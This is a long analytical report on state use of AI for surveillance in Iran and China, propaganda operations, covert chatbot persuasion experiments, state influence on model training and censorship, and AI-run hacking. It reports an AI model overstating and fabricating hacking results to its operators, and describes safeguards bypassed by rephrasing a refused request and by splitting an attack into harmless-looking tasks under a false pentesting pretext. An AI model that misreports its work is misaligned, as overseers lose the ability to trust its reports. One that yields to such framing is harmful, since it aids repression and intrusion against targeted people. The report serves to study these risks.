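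The other unit belonged to a seven-department organisation with offices across Iran, which claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 people in one year. The unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units fed their findings into a central system called Arman, and Claude helped build new screens for it. A person's file in Arman held their identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Arman was in use, but Anthropic gives no example of what officials did to anyone with a file there.

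Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it refused few of their requests for surveillance software. This problem is hard for any AI developer to solve because the code for a page that displays people's records looks much the same whether those people are hospital patients or suspects.

Two other Iranian cases were less advanced. One operator designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers, so that officials could link a car to the phones inside it. Another operator built spyware that recorded what people typed in Telegram, and prepared web pages that offered tools for getting round censorship but would deliver malware only to visitors in Iran. That operator used Claude for engineering and testing, not for live attacks, and Anthropic did not tie the work to a particular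 agency.

### AI in China's security offices

The operations inside China that Anthropic describes were mostly office work, and most were in daily use. One operator ran what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. Claude wrote its dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists, and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult". The templates had entries for each person's activities concerning China, their scandals, and their *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", weaknesses that officials can exploit. Some targets were private citizens. The operator also collected floor plans of religious buildings.

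Anthropic claimed in its overview of the trend that this unit had once been many teams of analysts and was now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month, and Axios repeated the claim. The detailed account of the case describes one operator running four streams of work that would otherwise have needed a team, but it gives no earlier staff numbers or monthly count. The saving in labour is believable, but its size is uncertain.

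A local state security bureau used Claude to produce daily briefings on overseas dissidents and human rights organisations. It then turned the procedure into a manual for the rest of the bureau that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual is better evidence of institutional use than any single briefing because it was written for colleagues who were expected to follow it. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which would help anyone who wanted to identify or confront the marchers.

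Two related users worked on what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The other user, at a police academy, asked for a weekly report. Claude refused, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people before they could file official complaints, summoning them for coercive questioning, and monitoring their movements and messages. Anthropic does not say whether police carried any of this out.

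Some of this work was small in scale. A contractor who probably served government clients used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity. A couple of clerks with good English could handle that many. Claude was presumably cheaper and more convenient, since it also put the results into the official format and vocabulary.

Chinese police may do most of their AI work without OpenAI's models. The user with links to Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI caught planning a smear campaign against a Japanese politician also reported systematic use of AI for monitoring and profiling, mainly with open-weight models. The user claimed that teams in one province had tried the Chinese-made language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as well as YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The same user described the arrest and interrogation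 of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but OpenAI does not say that AI helped identify her.

### Evidence from outside the AI companies

The best evidence of what happens to people under surveillance comes from older systems that journalists and human rights researchers have studied for years. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reviews this evidence for six systems in six countries, using public sources in English.

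Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor Uyghurs. It combines biometric and medical records with data on people's locations, messages and utility use, and with databases of second-hand cars. Cameras connected to it run software meant to recognise Uyghurs by their appearance. Officials can also record in it that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Sania and colleagues report that the platform directs people towards detention and re-education camps.

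Investigators found that AI helped to gather the facts in this system, but simple rules, not a model's predictions, determined whom police detained. Faults in early versions also labelled some people as high-risk by mistake, yet according to Ryan and colleagues police had orders to follow the platform without question. A government that is willing to lock people up on weak evidence does not need a highly capable model for mass repression.

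In Moscow, the authorities presented a face recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also said that police had arrested them shortly before major holidays, when they were not protesting. Sfera draws on passport and public service databases, and Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its restrictions. This is some of the clearest evidence linking AI to harm by a government, because it concerns a working system and actual detentions. However, the evidence is second-hand, and 141 detentions are very few in a city of many millions, although the arrests may have deterred other people from protesting.

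Ryan and colleagues used procurement documents, police announcements and state media to study current practice across China. The Pudong district of Shanghai has a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to badly sorted rubbish. By 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 one town in the district ordered a system that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers made an arrest within 17 minutes. Hangzhou and many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek models to such systems. Ryan and colleagues think the use of language models in these systems is still at an early stage, and that the models are most useful for making sense of large amounts of data quickly.

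They also describe AI in courts and prisons. A prison in Guangzhou introduced a face recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to map prisoners' characteristics, contacts and family backgrounds to predict trends and choose "control strategies". Government-backed developers are working on models that can monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models handle these languages poorly. Some are in testing.

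Officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what such systems can do, and Ryan and colleagues warn that some of the claims may be marketing or propaganda. The evidence is stronger for Shanghai's criminal justice system, because two academics had inside access to it. Its "206 System" helped decide whether to jail suspects before trial, using more than 50 variables that included occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but not how it worked.

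A newer Shanghai system can recommend that a case go to court or that someone go to prison. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient must explain why and complete an approval form. Officially the prosecutor decides, but disagreeing with the software creates extra work and attracts a superior's attention. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7 per cent, so few prosecutors are likely to disagree with it often.

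### Why false alarms matter less to some governments

Suppose a government uses software to scan the records of 10 million people for 1,000 dissidents. The software detects 90 per cent of the dissidents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The police get a list of roughly 10,900 names, made up of 900 dissidents and about 10,000 other people, so a person on the list has about a one in twelve chance of being a dissident. Because dissidents are so rare, even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more wrong names than right ones.

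An accountable police force would struggle to use this list. If each name took two days of an officer's time to check, the list would keep about 100 officers busy for a year. If the police skipped the checks and arrested everyone, they would face 10,000 innocent people with lawyers, votes and newspapers willing to print their stories. Judges would soon stop granting warrants based on the software alone.

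The software's mistakes matter less to a ruler who wants people to be afraid. The police can question all 10,900 people, and the innocent ones will tell their friends about it. Keeping quiet is still much safer than dissent, because someone who keeps quiet has a one in 1,000 chance of a visit from the police, while a dissident has a nine in ten chance. The threat would lose much of its force only if the software made so many mistakes that obedience no longer offered much protection. The order to police in Xinjiang to follow their platform without question fits this reasoning, although their superiors may simply have trusted the software.

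Errors still hurt such a ruler. Police busy with harmless people have less time to look for the 100 dissidents the software missed, and a ruler trying to break up a real conspiracy needs the right names. Arresting loyal citizens can also turn them into opponents, which is one reason to treat the question of whether surveillance keeps rulers in power separately.

A language model could cheaply run a second check by reading everything that each person on the list had written. If it had the same error rates as the first system and its mistakes were independent, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about ten and still keep 810 of the dissidents. But its mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. If the first system flagged someone for a bitter joke about the president, a model reading the same joke might make the same mistake. And if an official asked the model to set out the case against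 each person, it might produce one against nearly all of them. A well-written dossier on an innocent person could be more dangerous than a score alone, because it gives a busy officer reasons to believe the accusation.

### Surveillance by democracies

The same arithmetic applies to elected governments. A scan like SKYNET's, covering 55 million people, would wrongly flag about 55,000 of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Sania and colleagues found several of the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, including the use of administrative records for policing, gaps in the law, and human checks that were mainly a formality. They looked for features that make abuse easier but left those that restrain it for later research, so their comparison does not show that the danger is equal in both.

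Amsterdam showed restraint with SlimmeCheck, a system it developed to detect welfare fraud. Tests showed that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. After a series of bias audits, officials dismantled it, making it the only one of the six systems that a government has formally abandoned. False alarms counted against it because outsiders could measure them and the city was accountable for them.

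Britain has exercised less restraint. Thirteen police forces use vans with live face recognition, and their number is growing. Unlike the platform in Xinjiang, the technology has been tested by outside evaluators, and the results of the pilots are public. But auditors from the University of Essex found that officers had wide discretion to decide when its use was proportionate, and that procedures varied between deployments. Britain regulates the technology through a patchwork of recommendations.

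In the United States, private organizations control much of the surveillance. Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates, operates in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. Officers who search the data must record a reason, but investigations have found many reasons too vague to audit. Federal agencies can also get round state laws on number-plate data because camera owners and police share it informally. No single authority runs the network, so a city that ends its contract removes only its own cameras.

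US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, has used face recognition to search driving licence databases for undocumented immigrants, as Hussain notes. Moscow's authorities used a fare payment system and passport data to find protesters. In both countries, officials used facial images that people had given the state for other reasons. The governments' aims differ, since enforcing immigration law is lawful and punishing peaceful protest is an abuse. By the test for misuse set out earlier, the important question about ICE is whether a court or legislature could examine such searches and stop them. Incorrect matches also harm people in democracies, as when American police wrongly arrested a Black man because of one.

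Mistakes by the Israeli system Lavender could be fatal. Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, developed it to identify suspected militants in Gaza and recommend them as targets. According to the investigations that Sania and colleagues reviewed, it had a 10 per cent error margin, and the behaviour it treated as suspicious included changing phones or addresses every few months, which is common in wartime. If that margin refers to the people it flagged, Lavender was far more accurate than the software in the example above, which got about 92 per cent of names wrong, but it would still have misidentified about 100 of every 1,000 people flagged.

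The Israeli military says that analysts check whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules. The investigations found that analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each target, confirming that the person was male. If so, the check could catch few of the errors that mattered, because a wrongly identified man would pass it.

Israel has elections, independent courts and journalists who could expose Lavender. But the people Lavender singled out could not vote in Israeli elections, and the immigrants ICE was looking for and most of the people SKYNET scored could not vote in American ones. An elected government has much less to fear from false alarms when the people wrongly flagged cannot vote it out. Pressure can still come from abroad. Israel has reportedly stopped using Lavender, partly because of international criticism, but this is unconfirmed.

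## Do states use AI for propaganda, and does it change minds?

Several governments use AI to produce propaganda. Judging how much it matters requires knowing what an operation produced (its output), how many real people saw it (its reach), and whether those people then thought or acted differently (its effect).

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran the best-known propaganda campaign from before language models, around the 2016 US election. At its height, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone, but researchers still disagree about what impact they had.

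An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic grade most of the operations they find on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A Category One operation stays on a single platform, a Category Three operation appears in several communities on several platforms, and a Category Four operation has reached the mainstream media. The scale measures reach, so an operation could be graded Category Four without changing anyone's opinion.

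### What the operations produced and who saw it

All the operations in this table promoted a government's interests, but the evidence that a government controlled them varies a good deal.

| Operation | Who was behind it | Output | Reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's "cyber special operations" | Chinese law enforcement, according to a user associated with it | Over 50,000 posts by one unit (user's figure) | Fewer than 150 posts with more than 300 shares or comments (user's figure) | OpenAI |
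| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Probably a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients | Short comments and images | Category One | OpenAI |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Probably China-based; institution unknown | Short comments and cartoons | Category One | OpenAI |
| "Fish Food" | People linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | Posts in Russian, English and Spanish | Top of Category Three | OpenAI |
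| "No Bell" | Probably someone in Russia | Long articles and Facebook posts about Africa | Bottom of Category Four | OpenAI |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | The Russian state | Daily radio content, online posts and forged documents | Category Four | Anthropic |
| Russian state-media desks | Four accounts supplying Sputnik, RT and RIA Novosti (high confidence) | Articles, captions and scripts | No rating; one matching post had about 2,000 views | Anthropic |
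| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | Three state propaganda institutions | Manuals, campaign plans and posts in six languages | Category Three | Anthropic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) | About 300 fake accounts, reports and UN testimony | Category Three | Anthropic |

The Chinese programme has by far the largest reported workforce. The user who described it to ChatGPT claimed that 300 people worked on it in one province and that other provinces had similar teams. Yet by the user's count, only about one post in 330 drew more than 300 shares or comments.

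The smear campaign that ChatGPT had refused to help plan did even worse. It targeted Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and began in October 2025 after she criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to email complaints about her to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and to use fake accounts to stir up anger about American tariffs and distract from relations with China. OpenAI traced the campaign's hashtag, which called her a "right-wing symbiont", to several websites. The most popular cartoon it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. The ChatGPT user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

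But much of the programme was meant to silence individual critics, which doesn't require an audience. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing with them on X and then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for it returned impostors instead, but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. The user also said that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The programme may have been more effective at silencing critics than at influencing the public, since its progress reports said that some targets had posted less or stopped altogether.

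According to OpenAI, operators in the "Data Center Bandwagon" cluster posed as Americans from various backgrounds and used ChatGPT to write comments blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts on X posted these comments next to links to genuine news stories. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators asked for cartoons that attacked US trade policy and showed President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. Americans were already arguing about data centres and electricity prices, and a Chinese network joining in does not make either side wrong.

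### Borrowing an audience

The Russian operations in the table had more reach, largely because they used audiences that others had built. The AI-written batch whose views varied so widely came from "Fish Food". A post from an X account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

The person behind "No Bell" had almost no success on social media, where the operation's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but real African news websites published its articles. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. The author photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

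The Russian operation in the Central African Republic had its own radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, founded in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into content that sounded like the work of local journalists. Claude also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". After the operator scored staff members' articles, Claude recommended whom to dismiss. It refused to help name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them.

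Anthropic concludes that, of the operations it found, those distributed through state media had the widest genuine reach. But Radio Lengo Songo, Sputnik and RT would have had audiences without Claude. AI gave these outlets cheaper labour. One supplier, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic could not tell how much of any outlet's output had passed through Claude.

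The Iranian institutions used Claude in much the same way, for planning work. One ran a "content factory" called Catapult. Its dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public statements under invented identities and paid to promote them on more than 100 channels. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Iranian operators also attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND and Brookings.

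Part of the campaign run for the United Arab Emirates targeted diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council. The campaign's operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to give there, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, and kept any mention of the Emirates out of both speeches. Anthropic states in its summary that the testimony was delivered, but in its detailed account that it could not confirm this. Such testimony could matter even if only a few dozen diplomats heard it, and a scale based on public reach would not capture this effect.

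Anthropic did not establish that a government sponsored any of the other five influence operations in its September 2026 report, but some of them served people in power. A user in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 posts that praised a minister and were made to look like spontaneous public opinion. The posts never spread beyond a circle of fake accounts and local influencers.

The Malaysian case most resembles Hinton's scenario of an AI system with information about every voter. The Istanbul company behind it combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. A user of the platform requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities, or that the company had won the government contract it was seeking.

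LKM Company, a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and changed its political position to suit whoever was paying. Most of the articles drew little response. Clients may pay for propaganda that few people see because they can easily count articles and views, but it is much harder to find out whether the views came from people or whether anybody was convinced. Officials who report numbers of posts to their superiors have a similar reason not to examine the results closely.

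None of these cases involves a Western government, but company threat reports would not cover a use that the company permits.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Threat reports seldom show what an operation could do before it had AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. The website posed as an American news outlet, and the BBC and researchers at Clemson University had identified it as part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it copied articles with small changes from other sites, mainly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From 20 September, its operators used a language model to rewrite the articles. They left some of the model's notes in the published text, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and put Democrats in a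 negative light.

The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. Production had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the earlier, busier months as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. They could not rule out that something else at the site, such as its budget, changed at the same time.

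The model also gave the operators a wider choice of material, because it could translate Russian state media and add a political slant to mainstream stories that had none. To measure variety, the researchers used software to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share belonging to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article is entirely about one topic and rises as the article is spread over more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more subjects, though its wider range of sources suggests that it did.

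To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine. They chose ten at random from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. So the operators published far more without any measurable loss of persuasiveness. The study did not measure how many people read the site, so we can't conclude that the operators persuaded 2.4 times as many people.

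DC Weekly's one great success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The site's operators crafted such stories carefully, and the thousands of AI-rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. Those articles may therefore have helped the yacht story even if nobody read them. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, similar ones appeared under the names of other American cities.

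### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference that makes in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

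The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. A later group of professional canvassers moved it by 6.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. With this practice, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

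The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and responded within a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at telling when their partner had made things up. This is useful to a propagandist, because a stream of plausible falsehoods may work about as well as facts.

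The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers tested for it about four and a half months later.

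### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, which lasted 14 minutes on average in the first experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people who are using it for their own purposes. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

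For one group, the assistant secretly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction to do this. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

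The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. The margin of error for the campaign runs from 1.6 points away from its position to 3.7 points toward it, so its true effect on the vote may be zero.

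The covert campaign was weak partly because many people never encountered it. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the covert group, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned. Exposure was this low even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and had already responded to low exposure by adding economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

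The messages had little effect even when they were delivered. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. The covert passages about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

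Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, so a covert campaign on a more divisive issue would probably have even less effect. But they also kept their instructions restrained and did not train a model specifically to persuade. A government that used more aggressive instructions and trained a model for persuasion might get a larger effect, at a greater risk of discovery.

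### Why persuasive systems can have little influence

The two sets of results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a conversation they had arranged, while Velez and colleagues also measured how often persuasion happens when people are left to themselves.

Suppose a government wants to influence a million foreign voters, and its fake accounts draw 2 per cent of them into a serious conversation about a policy. If 21 per cent of those 20,000 people change sides, the government gains 4,200 supporters, or 0.42 per cent of the electorate. If the effect then fades to a seventh, roughly as it did in the British experiments, 600 supporters remain. They could still decide a very close vote, and fading matters less when the conversations happen in the last week of a campaign. But 2 per cent is a generous assumption for accounts whose posts often get no response.

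If all million people already used a chatbot that the government secretly controlled, a shift of one point would bring the government 10,000 supporters, more than twice as many as the much more persuasive conversations. The one-point estimate is uncertain, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the comparison shows the value of an existing audience. Building that audience is slow, and a government caught controlling the chatbot can lose it quickly.

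Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models play eight political characters and reply to threads from an online debating forum. The models produced 11,520 replies on ordinary hardware. They stayed in character well and became more extreme when answering a counter-argument. Another language model scored the replies, so the study did not test whether they would convince people. The results do show that a government can produce this material on its own machines, where no AI company would see it, but it would still have to find readers.

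Some operators have tried to hold real conversations. The exposed case closest to the experiments was run in the interest of the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, rather than a state. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and talk to the activist's contacts, who already trusted the activist and, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise what was happening. Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their views. A state could use the same method, and view counts would not measure its effect.

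The evidence for Hinton's claim about manipulating electorates is therefore mixed. AI can change minds in conversation better than skilled people can, but there is no evidence from the state-linked operations described here that it can do so in a real electorate. Neither persuasion study tested his example of messages that talk people out of voting, which might take less persuasion than changing their opinion.

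### When the state influences the model

A government can also influence the output of other people's AI systems. It doesn't need fake accounts to do this, because users come to these systems with their own questions.

State propaganda can get into AI models without any plan to manipulate them. Developers train models on text from the web, and where a government controls the press, a lot of that text repeats the official line. Waight, Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in six studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They searched a large public collection of training text for material matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of those in Chinese, which was about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions,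 up to 24 per cent matched.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text could change a model's answers. They trained Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the training had no effect. The change carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. In ordinary training, a few thousand documents would be mixed in with billions of others, so the experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but not how much it does so in commercial models.

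Commercial models show the expected pattern. The researchers asked them the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the models' answers in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. The 37-country result is only a correlation, and people in such countries may write more favourably about their rulers for other reasons, including fear. But it suggests that people in countries with a controlled press may get some of the official view even from a foreign chatbot.

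Governments can also tell developers directly what a model may say. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many such services to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models 0 to 2.8 per cent.

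Some of the answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this, whereas a refusal would at least have shown that the subject was sensitive.

Pan and Xu also checked whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with the training text playing a part, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. The one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules refused least. These results suggest deliberate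 restriction, though Pan and Xu caution that they did not prove the rules caused it. They tested models from 2023 and early 2025, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same requests about different countries. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or imaginary country. They also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the proposed event was a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar priority in Chinese censorship of social media, where officials more consistently suppressed posts that might bring people together than posts that only criticised the government.

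The difference between requests about China and requests about other countries also appeared in open-weight models. If a developer has trained a refusal into a model's weights, the refusal stays in every downloaded copy, so a student in Brazil might run into a Chinese political restriction on their own laptop. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the behaviour came from the weights and how much came from filters that a company had added to its own service.

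None of these studies measured whether the slanted answers or refusals changed what users believed. The best indirect evidence comes from a smaller test by Velez and colleagues, who paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. It presented social media positively to some of them and gave the others a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income, and about 60 per cent of that shift remained three weeks later. A slanted answer may therefore affect opinion when people have come to discuss the subject. However, only about 0.5 per cent of Americans' conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections or voting.

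Companies in democracies can slant their chatbots too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to spot because nobody had asked about South Africa. A slanted reply to a political question is harder for one user to recognise, but researchers can look for it by asking several models the same question, or by asking one model in two languages.

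## Have states handed hacking operations to AI agents?

Hacking is the clearest available test of Hinton's third premise, that using AI well means giving it the aim and letting it find the means. An operator can give an agent a target and leave it to find a way in. Trying a stolen password shows within seconds whether it opens an account, so the agent can correct a failed attempt at once. People who run a propaganda campaign, by comparison, may never learn whether it worked. The agent's exchanges with its language model also leave a written record that investigators can sometimes read.

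Hacking is a fairly easy test for premise 3 to pass, because hackers have less reason than military commanders to keep control. They lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, and an AI agent that goes wrong inside a foreign ministry's computers does not endanger its own side's soldiers. Spies do have some reason for caution, since a clumsy AI agent may alert the victim. Premise 3 would look weak if states kept agents under close control even in hacking. But states that give agents more freedom in hacking might still keep much closer control of weapons.

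### Four levels of delegation

Hackers can leave more or less of an attack to an AI system:

1. Advice: the hacker asks questions and does all the work.
2. Single tasks: the AI system writes a program or a deceptive email, and the hacker decides how to use it.
3. Whole stages: an agent completes one part of an attack, such as surveying the target's computers, and then waits for instructions.
4. Whole operations: people choose the targets and may approve important steps, while agents do most of the rest.

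The case of the Iranian operator who built spyware aimed at Telegram users belongs at the single-task level, because Claude helped with engineering and testing but not with live attacks. One could add a fifth level, at which agents also choose which organisations to attack. OpenAI's agents did something like that when they broke into Hugging Face, but no published state case goes that far.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

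In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found hackers using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, but the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

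The hackers had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When an operator entered a target, the program divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Once inside a network, it decided which machines to try next. People kept the decisions most likely to cause trouble for their government, approving the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take, and left the rest of each operation to Claude.

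Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work but does not explain how it calculated this share, which depends on what one measures. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If the shorter times go together, and the longer times do too, the operator contributed about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time. Those few minutes included the most important decisions, but someone who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of technical work has to rely heavily on the agent's account of what it found.

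That account was often wrong. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Delegation still made sense because checking a password takes seconds. It would make less sense when results are slow or dangerous to check, such as whether a building is a weapons factory. The model that made these errors is also now more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to how reliable current agents are.

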